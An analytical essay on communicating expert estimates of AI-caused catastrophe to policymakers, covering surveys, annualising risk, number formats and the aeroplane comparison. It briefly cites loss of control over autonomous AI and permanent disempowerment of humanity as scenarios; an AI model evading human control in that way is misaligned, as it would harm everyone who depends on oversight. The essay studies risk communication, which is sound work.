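# Ways of presenting modest probabilities of AI catastrophe to policymakers

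## What the probabilities are and how they get dismissed

Many researchers, company executives and professional forecasters have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)". *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios article, defines the term as a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe and describes two broad ways such a catastrophe could happen. People could use very capable AI to build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, or they could lose control of AI systems that act on their own.

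Many of these numbers lie between a fraction of one percent and about 25 percent. Advocates of AI regulation worry that officials will treat a 5 percent chance of disaster as zero because disaster is still unlikely. They therefore present the risk in other ways: they compare it with boarding a faulty aeroplane, multiply the probability by the world's population, set it against the accident rates that nuclear regulators accept, or drop the number and describe what would follow if AI reached a certain level. Whether any of this is good practice depends first on what the numbers represent.

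### Estimates from panels and surveys

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a large tournament in which entrants estimated the probabilities of various disasters by 2100. Some entrants were superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions, and others were specialists in the dangers concerned. According to The Irish Times, the superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least a tenth of the population at 2.1 percent. The AI specialists gave higher figures. Both groups answered before the present generation of AI systems existed, so their estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

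The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and surveyed them about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by its end. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance that AI causes this at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent. Each set of figures assumes a pace of progress, so an overall estimate would also require judging how likely slow and rapid progress are.

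AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers in several rounds since 2016, and its 2022 round is the source of the aeroplane comparison. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The same question then had a median of 5 percent and a mean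 of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The mean is higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. According to the commentator Richard Hanania, a quarter of respondents in the latest round answered 1 percent or less, and a quarter answered 25 percent or more, including some who answered 100 percent. Only about one person in ten replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew on. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the 2023 round because many of the questions start from an existential-risk perspective.

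Experts give probabilities of similar size for a much shorter period when the bar for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks each have a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10 percent.

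### Estimates from individuals

The personal estimates became widely known in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off a public dispute. Evan Hubinger, head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10 percent. He gave this as his own view, not the company's, and rates the risk from present models as low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. In the same month Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", as International Business Times reports in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that things had a 25 percent chance of going "really, really badly", according to Axios'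 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Some researchers give far higher probabilities, often with a condition attached or no date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two such estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50 percent with no time span, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70 percent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Sources give different figures for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy: 99 percent in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 99.9 percent in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and 99.99 percent in Axios. The implied chance of human survival therefore ranges from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. At the other extreme, the prominent AI scientist Yann LeCun puts the risk at practically zero.

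| Who | Outcome | Time span | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | The Irish Times |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | At least 10% of people killed | By 2100 | 2.1% | The Irish Times |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
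| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | By 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% | Axios |
| Hinton, 2026 | All humans killed | Within a decade | 10% | International Business Times |
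| Hubinger, 2026 | All humans killed | Within a decade | Over 10% | Financial Express |

### Different outcomes under one number

These figures do not all refer to the same outcome, though people often quote them as if they did. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an opponent of building superhuman AI, told Scripps News that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying" (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Disempowerment means that people permanently lose control over their future, though they may survive. Amodei's phrase is undefined and could mean extinction, disempowerment or something milder, yet Axios lists his 25 percent among the figures that echo Hubinger's position on extinction.

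The same forecasters give very different probabilities under different definitions of catastrophe. Quoting the superforecasters' 2.1 percent as a chance of extinction would overstate their extinction estimate more than fivefold. The median expert on the 2026 panel gives a 1 to 5 percent chance, depending on the pace of progress, that an AI catastrophe will kill over a tenth of humanity by 2050, but a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the same year.

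News reports easily blur such differences. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* sets Hinton's 10 percent beside a 10 percent from the study of 272 experts. It calls the second less alarming, but doesn't convey how different the two are. In the study, a million deaths would count, which is about one person in 8,300 worldwide, and so would a purely financial loss. The experts also rated 24 risks separately, while NDTV gives a single chance. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers about "the end of humanity" before 2050, and included a comparable permanent loss of control in that phrase. Three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, while others called the risk low or said that too little is known to estimate it.

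Press reports also misstate the time span. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which runs to 2036. The summary above the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", and The Irish Times gives 2030. Both versions apply the same 10 percent to less than half the time, which implies a much higher yearly risk than Hubinger's estimate.

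### Credence and frequency

An airline's accident rate is a frequency, a measure of how often something has happened in many comparable cases. Anyone with the records can calculate it by dividing the number of crashes by the number of flights. Nobody can do this for extinction by AI, which has never happened and could happen only once. Hinton's 10 percent is a credence, a person's degree of belief that something will happen, stated as a probability. He told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. AI Impacts warns more mildly that even experts may judge unprecedented events poorly, so readers should treat the numbers from its survey with care.

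Credences can be checked against frequencies once many forecasts have resolved. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of several hundred events and about a tenth of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated, and that record is a reason to trust the forecaster's next 10 percent estimate. Superforecasters have earned such records on questions that resolve soon. No one has a comparable record on disasters decades away, and collecting more cases cannot settle the disagreement between 0.38 percent and over 10 percent, because there are none. A survey median does not solve this problem, because it is the middle opinion of a group, which can be worth knowing but is not a frequency.

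A credence can still guide a decision. A minister deciding whether to evacuate a town beside a little-studied volcano has to act on somebody's judgement, and will want to know whether volcanologists put the chance of an eruption at 1 percent or 30 percent. Some critics doubt that estimates of AI risk deserve even as much weight as the volcanologists' estimate.

### Thresholding and probability neglect

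A hypothetical 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 can illustrate how different presentations of the same estimate change the impression it gives. That figure is well above the superforecasters' estimate and well below Hubinger's.

An official who hears a 3 percent estimate may dismiss it as something that will not happen. This is thresholding, which means treating every probability below some cut-off as zero. People do this daily, mostly with good reason, since nobody can plan for every remote mishap. It goes wrong when the possible harm is very large, because the size of the harm plays no part in the decision. An official with a 5 percent cut-off would ignore a 3 percent chance of extinction just as they would ignore a 3 percent chance of losing a suitcase. The result also depends on how someone divides up the risk. If the 3 percent consists of six mutually exclusive routes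 to extinction, each with a 0.5 percent chance, an official with a 1 percent cut-off would act on the total but dismiss every route when considering them one at a time.

Many people dismiss the number for other reasons. LeCun rejects the estimate itself. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (for Field, AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Others may accept the 3 percent and think the benefits of AI justify the risk. Better wording doesn't answer any of these objections. One reader of Hanania also points out that forecasters may give low numbers because they expect governments to prevent the disaster. If so, a low forecast is not a reason to leave AI alone.

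Probability neglect is the opposite error, in which people react to how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named it in work on public fear of terrorism and similar dangers. A person who vividly imagines everyone dying may demand the same measures at 0.003 percent as at 3 percent, and may accept sacrifices that only the larger risk could justify. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that frightened people may hand power to those who do not deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety.

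The same insensitivity can also make people indifferent. If listeners react to a risk only according to how it makes them feel, and they feel nothing about extinction in 2100 because they cannot picture it, then a rise in its probability from 3 percent to 30 percent will not change their reaction much.

However, people who respond the same way to different probabilities aren't necessarily ignoring them. Another reader of Hanania argues that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since in either case the aim would be to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Someone who reasons like this has taken the probability into account, and would presumably answer differently if it were one in a billion.

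A vivid account of the disaster may keep an official from rounding the 3 percent probability down to zero, but it may also keep the official from thinking about the number at all.

### Framing devices

A framing device restates or compares a probability in a way that changes how people receive it without changing the estimate. For example, a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 can be restated as 3 chances in 100, about 1 in 33, or a 97 percent chance that AI does not cause extinction by then. After discussing a 10 percent chance of doom, the column in The Irish Times ends by joking that the good news is that the odds on humans still existing in 2030 are "almost 90 per cent". Readers can use arithmetic to check whether a restatement is correct, but two correct restatements may leave very different impressions.

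Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The number is the same as the AI estimate, but that doesn't establish whether the comparison is fair. An aircraft maker can test its figures against the records of many flights, while a subjective estimate of the chance of extinction has no such record to support it. Anyone who draws the comparison needs to give reasons to think the two cases are alike in the respects that matter, including the kind of probability involved and the time it covers.

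## Choosing the time span and the form of the number

The simplest way to reframe an estimate is to restate it over a different period or in a different form. A 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 also implies some chance per decade, per year and per day, and a speaker can express any of these as a percentage, a ratio or a word.

### Converting between time spans

The usual way to annualise a risk is to assume that the danger is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. If the yearly probability of disaster is p, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T. That has to equal 1 − P, where P is the probability of disaster over the whole period. Solving for p gives:

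p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

There are 74 years between 2026 and 2100, so the 3 percent becomes 1 − 0.97^(1/74), which is about 0.041 percent a year, or 1 in 2,430. Hinton's 10 percent within a decade becomes 1.05 percent a year, or about 1 in 95. That yearly risk is about 25 times as high, although 10 percent is only about three times 3 percent. The conversion is most useful for comparing estimates that cover different periods. By the same formula, the misdated version of Hubinger's estimate, 10 percent by 2030, comes to about 2.6 percent a year.

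Dividing the probability by the number of years gives almost the same answer as the formula when the probability is small, but a much lower one when it is large. Williams's 70 percent within three years comes to 23 percent a year by division and 33 percent by the formula.

| Period | Chance of extinction in that period | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.00011% | 1 in 890,000 |
| One year | 0.041% | 1 in 2,430 |
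| Four years | 0.16% | 1 in 610 |
| Ten years | 0.41% | 1 in 240 |
| 74 years, to 2100 | 3% | 1 in 33 |

Every row restates the same 3 percent risk, assuming the yearly risk is constant. Only the figure in the last row would exceed a 1 percent cut-off. If governments serve four-year terms, eighteen in a row could each judge the risk during their own term too small to act on, even though nearly all of the 3 percent risk would fall within their combined terms.

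### When the yearly risk is not constant

A constant yearly risk is a reasonable model of floods or car crashes, where conditions are much the same from year to year, but a poor model of a danger that comes mostly from one technical transition. Suppose the whole 3 percent falls within the five years in which AI systems first overtake people at most kinds of work. The risk in each of those years is then 0.61 percent, or 1 in 165, about fifteen times the average of 0.041 percent. In the other 69 years it is zero, so the average is wrong for every year of the period.

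The average can also make years without a catastrophe look more reassuring than they are. If the yearly risk is constant, a world that reaches 2050 unharmed has about a 2 percent risk remaining before 2100. But if the transition is simply late, the full 3 percent risk remains.

The risks in different years may not be independent either. Whether AI causes extinction may depend on something that stays the same from year to year, such as whether people can control systems far more capable than themselves. Someone might arrive at 3 percent by thinking it 97 percent likely that people can control them. On that view, a single unknown fact settles the outcome for every year.

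The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave probabilities for several dates, which shows whether the experts expect the yearly risk to stay constant. If progress is rapid, their medians imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.2 percent until 2050 and 0.1 percent after that. If progress is slow, the yearly risk starts at about 0.02 percent, rises to 0.05 percent between 2030 and 2050, and then falls back to 0.02 percent. These figures are rough, since the median at each date may come from a different expert, but in both cases the risk falls after 2050.

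For the same reason, nobody should extend an estimate past its end date. Extending the yearly rate from Hinton's ten-year estimate to 2100 gives a 54 percent chance of extinction, but the estimate does not support that figure.

### Experiments with longer time spans

The idea that a longer span makes people take a risk more seriously comes from research on seat belts and insurance. In 1978 most American motorists did not wear seat belts. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, suggested that the risk of any single trip was too small to worry them. It cited an earlier experiment in which people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. All five had the same expected loss (the probability multiplied by the damage) and about the same premium. Seventy-three percent of players insured against a 25 percent chance of losing $1,980,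 but only 33 percent insured against a 0.2 percent chance of losing $247,500, which would have cost them the farm.

The chance of dying on one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury about 1 in 100,000. Over 50 years of driving, or some 40,000 trips, the chances rise to about 1 percent and 33 percent. Slovic and his co-authors recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a University of Oregon newspaper and gave each of them either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Ten percent of the single-trip group thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39 percent of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Fifty-four percent of the first group and 78 percent of the second supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags.

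This evidence is weaker than it looks. The single-trip group also read that seat belts were unnecessary, while the lifetime group read that they were important, so these arguments may have caused some or all of the difference. With about 40 people in each group, the 24-point gap in support for a law has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that the attitudes might not last or affect behaviour.

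Later studies of flooding included no such competing statements, but their findings are mixed. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) reports two studies in which people who were told the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who were told the risk for one year. But *Risk communication nudges and flood insurance demand* (Robinson, Botzen and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which presenting cumulative probabilities had no significant effect on homeowners' average demand for flood insurance. Demand tended to rise among younger homeowners and those worried about climate change, and to fall among older homeowners and those less worried. If officials respond to AI risk in the same way, a longer span might persuade those who are already concerned and put off the rest.

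A longer span may also do little if the resulting number is still small. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes online experiments in which more people kept buying hypothetical flood insurance when they saw the risk stated over many years. Restating a 1 percent yearly risk as 10 percent over ten years could help, but restating 0.1 percent a year as 1 percent over a decade might not be enough. The researchers suggest that insurers could quote 18 percent over 200 years. That calculation is sound for a river whose behaviour is not expected to change, but a forecast of AI risk that stops at 2100 cannot be extended in the same way.

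The yearly risk in the 3 percent example is less than half of that 0.1 percent. However, forecasters usually give AI risk over decades, so an advocate who quotes "3 percent by 2100" already has the benefit of a long span. The experiments therefore apply mainly to converting such an estimate into a yearly figure. Restating it as 0.041 percent a year is arithmetically correct but makes it easier to dismiss.

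### Which time span suits which decision

If the yearly risk is constant, a one-year figure and a figure for the period to 2100 carry the same information, and neither is an exaggeration in itself. One objection to quoting the risk to 2100 is that almost any danger looks large over a long enough period. Even 0.041 percent a year passes 50 percent after about 1,700 years. But a one-year figure makes almost any slow danger look negligible. The error comes from comparing a risk over one period with a cost over another.

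Comparing a risk with the effort of avoiding it is misleading when the two cover different time spans. A driver who weighs a 33 percent lifetime chance of injury against the effort of buckling up once overstates the case for seat belts, because avoiding the lifetime risk means buckling up 40,000 times. The ratio of benefit to effort is the same for one trip as for all of them. A government understates the case for a treaty meant to last for decades if it compares the treaty's whole cost with one year's risk of extinction.

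A yearly figure suits a yearly decision, such as setting a budget or renewing a licence, as long as it is an estimate for that year and not an average over the century. Officials also need a yearly figure to compare AI with nuclear power or aviation, where safety targets are set per year or per hour. For a law or treaty that will stand for decades, the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 is more useful.

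Some decisions do not fit a calendar period. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of a new AI system needs to know how much that release adds to the risk, whenever the harm might come. A forecast for all AI by 2100 does not provide that figure, even if it is divided by 74 to get an annual one.

Decisions about delay are the hardest case. On the constant model, delaying an effective precaution by a year adds a 0.041 percent chance of extinction. If the precaution has to be in place before a transition that could begin at any time, the same delay could expose the world to the full 3 percent. A minister who asks how much risk another year of waiting would add therefore needs a view about when the danger will come, which the annualised figure leaves out.

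### "1 in 33" and "3 in 100"

The form of the number also affects how large the risk seems. In 2011 the psychologist Stefania Pighin and her colleagues reported that people judge an event more likely when its chance is written as "1 in 12" than as "10 in 120". They called this the 1-in-X effect. On this evidence, "1 in 33" should sound more alarming than "3 in 100", though the two are practically equal.

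The effect has held up, but it is smaller than it first appeared. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, repeated the test five times and found no statistically significant difference in three of them. When they pooled their results with the original ones, covering 1,131 people, the average difference was 0.42 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). This effect is modest but clearly above zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.54.

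Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, then tested whether the form of the ratio makes people's estimates less accurate. They gave 975 adults four stories about the risk of catching a disease abroad, such as a 1 in 13 or 7 in 91 chance of malaria in Kenya. The 1-in-X form raised perceived risk by 0.63 standard deviations when people answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", but by only 0.19 when they answered with numbers. Its effect on whether they would cancel the trip was 0.17. People overestimated the true probability by an average of 6.0 percentage points with the 1-in-X form and 3.5 points with the other form. Part of this overestimation is probably due to the scale, since nobody can underestimate a 1.2 percent risk by more than 1.2 points. People who were better with numbers made smaller errors overall, but the choice of ratio affected them just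 as much.

The form of the ratio can also change what people do when money is at stake. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, gave 1,039 people £1 each. Participants could either give up a few pence for certain or take a 5 percent chance of losing the whole pound, which was written as "1 in 20" or "5 in 100". In seven of eight groups, fewer people took the gamble when they read "1 in 20", and the difference was statistically significant in four. In one of those four, 47 percent of those who read "1 in 20" took the gamble, compared with 68 percent of those who read "5 in 100". The effect disappeared when the certain loss rose from 5 pence to 7, which made the gamble clearly the better deal, so the form of the ratio seems to matter most when the choice is close.

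An older finding, called ratio bias, suggests the opposite. In the standard experiment, people try to draw a red jelly bean from one of two trays, one with 3 red beans out of 10 and the other with 30 out of 100. They tend to prefer the larger tray, even though the odds are identical. One explanation is that they pay more attention to the number of red beans than to the total. Sirota and colleagues point out that ratio bias usually appears when people compare two ratios side by side, and the 1-in-X effect when they judge one ratio alone. Pighin and colleagues add that nobody has yet established exactly when each effect prevails. A minister who hears "1 in 33" in a speech may therefore react differently from one who reads it in a table next to "30 in 1,000".

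Ratios have a further problem when the event can happen only once. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical leaflets, recommends "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because the first makes clear who the 100 are. There is no such group for human extinction. "Three in 100" makes a credence sound like a frequency, and a listener could take it to mean that 3 people in every 100 will die. A percentage with a date avoids some of this confusion.

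### Percentages, words and positive wording

Percentages may make a modest risk easier to dismiss. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a 2021 study, found that they were the clearest format, in that people's impressions of the risk varied least, but that they also made the risk seem lowest. It seemed higher as "x out of 100", higher again as "x out of 1000", and highest as "1 in x". The researchers suggest giving both a percentage and a ratio with a large denominator, which for the AI example would be "3 percent, or 30 in 1,000".

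Words such as "unlikely" are worse than either. *What Is My Cancer Risk?*, a 2009 analysis of online risk calculators, notes that "small" can mean 2 percent to one person and 10 percent to another. The expert panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress, so a briefing that called the risk "small" could hide the difference between them. A number can also be hard to interpret, especially without a time span. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* gives the example of a 7 percent risk of breast cancer, which is high over the next five years but low over a lifetime.

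A speaker can also present a 10 percent chance of death as a 90 percent chance of survival, which sounds better. In the COVID-19 study, people liked seeing how many patients would survive and seemed to find the result less concerning, but they may also have understood the numbers less well. The researchers recommend stating the number of deaths first and then adding the number of survivors once. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* cites similar guidance to show both versions and keep the same denominator and time period throughout.

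The positive version needs more care with AI than in medicine. A patient either dies or survives, so the chances of death and survival cover every outcome. A 97 percent chance that AI does not cause extinction by 2100 does not make AI "97 percent safe", because the 97 percent includes futures in which AI kills a billion people or permanently disempowers humanity.

The same confusion can arise when developers present a safety case for their own system, which is a structured argument for a claim such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to attach a probability to such a claim. In a small part of one argument, with only seven components, reaching 95 percent confidence overall required 99.3 percent confidence in each component. The remaining 5 percent is the chance that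 the argument fails to support the claim, but an executive who hears "95 percent confident that it is safe" might take it as the chance of disaster. A system can turn out to be harmless even when the argument for its safety was bad.

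## The aeroplane comparison

The aeroplane comparison takes the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe and applies it to a plane crash. An official may dismiss a 10 percent chance of human extinction, but hardly anyone would dismiss a 10 percent chance that their own flight will crash. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, popularised the comparison in 2023.

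### From the 2023 talks to September 2026

In a talk dated 9 March 2023, Harris and Raskin said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they cannot control AI. They likened this to boarding a plane when half of its engineers give a 10 percent chance that everybody goes down. They soon explained that they had not come to discuss runaway AI, and moved on to voice cloning, scams and the speed at which companies were releasing new systems. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* reports that the talk has had 3.6 million views and has informed briefings to state governors. When Raskin repeated the comparison on television, the presenter Lester Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!" Holt also asked Raskin for his own view of the risk, and he said he didn't know.

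Two weeks after the talk, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) opened their New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, with the same aeroplane comparison. They wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers" had answered a survey about AI risk, and that companies were racing to put all of humanity on the plane.

The comparison returned in September 2026, after Hubinger's estimate became news. In Axios's version, Boeing's head of safety replaces the divided engineers and also admits that Boeing still doesn't know how to make its next generation of aircraft safe. This fits Hubinger's position quite well, since he leads a safety team and worries more about future systems than present ones. *I don’t want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), a reader's letter in The Salt Lake Tribune, applies the 10 percent to a ticket that someone has offered you. *Would You Board a Plane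 With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026) starts from Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent "over the coming decades", but its flight attendant announces a 10 percent chance of a crash on a single flight.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who understand the machine report a substantial chance, say 10 percent, that it will kill everyone aboard.
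2. Nobody would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.
3. Building advanced AI puts everyone on Earth aboard.
4. So nobody should go ahead with building it, at least until the risk is much lower.

The conclusion also requires that experts' estimates be a fair guide to the actual risk, and that the reasons for refusing to board an aeroplane apply to AI. Harari and colleagues drew a milder conclusion, that companies should move at whatever speed "enables us to get this right". They used a survey estimate of the risk from future AI to argue for this caution with systems as powerful as GPT-4, the leading model of the time.

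### The survey behind the 10 percent

The statistic comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and 738 of them replied, a response rate of 17 percent. "Over 700" therefore counts everyone who answered any part of the survey. AI Impacts asked only some of them the question that produced the 10 percent figure, which was how likely it is that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The technology writer Mathias Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, reports that 162 people answered this question and 81 of them gave 10 percent or more. Another 149 answered a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from future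 AI advances of any kind, and their median answer was 5 percent.

Sundin's objection that the question had a response rate of only 4 percent (162 out of 4,271) is misleading because it treats respondents who were never shown the question as having declined it. AI Impacts showed each question to a random selection of respondents so that it could ask more questions in total. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that in the very similar 2023 round an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. If the same was true in 2022, the effective response rate was close to 17 percent. The smaller group does make the result less precise, giving "half" a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points. That margin does not account for differences between the people who replied and those who did not.

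Sundin's criticism of the choice of question is stronger. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the broader event must be at least as likely as the narrower one. AI Impacts suggests that the narrower question got the higher median either by chance, since different people answered each question, or because people tend to find a specific story more believable than a general description that includes it. Harris and Raskin quoted the higher of the two available figures. They also mentioned only extinction in their talk, though they restored disempowerment in the essay.

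But other answers in the survey support a similar claim. AI Impacts asked a larger group, 559 people by Sundin's count, to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Forty-eight percent gave at least 10 percent to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In the December 2024 round, the median answer to the broader extinction question also reached 10 percent. A writer can now correctly quote AI Impacts as saying that half of the researchers who replied see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Writing "half of AI researchers" would still overstate the result, because most of those invited did not reply.

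The critics in Scientific American were discussing the 2023 round, but their objections apply to 2022 as well. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply than busy senior ones. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully.

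Grace's best reply is about bias. In 2023, people who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else, so committed worriers cannot explain the result. But that finding also gives some support to Dietterich. If people who have thought little about the subject give the same typical answer as the whole group, the answer probably doesn't rest on much analysis. AI Impacts told participants in 2022 that the survey would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". Passengers would assume that an engineer who warned them about an aircraft had examined it for longer than that.

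### When half the engineers say 10 percent

Even in a perfect survey, "half say at least 10 percent" would not mean the risk is 10 percent, because the engineers' average estimate could be anywhere from 5 percent to nearly 55 percent. If five of ten engineers say 10 percent and the other five say zero, the average is 5 percent. If five say 100 percent and the others say just under 10, it is nearly 55 percent.

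In 2022, the people who answered the question about long-run effects gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 14 percent. A quarter of them gave it no chance, but others gave figures high enough to bring the mean up to that level.

A passenger would also want to know why the engineers disagree. The average of their answers is far too reassuring if five of them have found a crack in the wing and the other five haven't looked, but too alarming if five have tested the wing thoroughly and the others merely dislike the look of it. Harari and colleagues tell their readers nothing about the other half of the engineers.

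Correcting the statistic does little to weaken the comparison, though, because few people would board at 5 percent, 3 percent or even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent (about 1 in 263). The comparison therefore works against thresholding, since an official who would round 3 percent down to zero in a briefing would not do so at an airport. But it also encourages probability neglect. A listener who would refuse to fly at either 0.38 percent or 25 percent learns nothing from the comparison about which estimate is closer to the truth, or how much the difference matters.

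### 3 percent a flight and 3 percent by 2100

Airlines operate about 100,000 flights worldwide each day. If each had a 3 percent chance of crashing, there would be about 3,000 crashes a day. Anyone who set out to take 23 such flights would more likely than not die in a crash.

A comparison with driving gives the opposite impression. In the seat-belt study by Slovic and colleagues, the lifetime risk of dying on the road was about 1 percent, and most drivers accepted that risk. A 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is three times as large but covers a longer period, so it sounds like a somewhat worse version of a danger people already live with.

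| Danger | Chance per trip | Chance per year | Chance over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flight a week at 3% a flight | 3% | 79% | Almost 100% over 50 years |
| Extinction from AI, at 3% by 2100 | Not applicable | 0.041% | 3% over 74 years |
| Driving in the United States, 1970s | 1 in 3.5 million | About 0.02% | About 1% over 50 years |

Most of the gap between the two comparisons comes from the period over which the risk is spread. The aeroplane comparison puts the whole 3 percent into a few hours, and listeners know that people fly repeatedly. Spread evenly over 74 years, the same 3 percent gives each person a yearly risk about twice that of driving in the 1970s and nearly 2,000 times lower than that of taking the weekly flights.

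People also regard different levels of risk as normal for aeroplanes and cars. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones, which is why they see airlines as dangerous compared with cars "when they're really not". Regulators certify airliners to limits far below any figure in this table. A 3 percent chance of a crash is shocking partly because ordinary flights are so safe, while a 3 percent lifetime risk on the road is not far from what drivers already accept. The speaker's choice of comparison therefore sets the level of safety against which listeners will judge AI.

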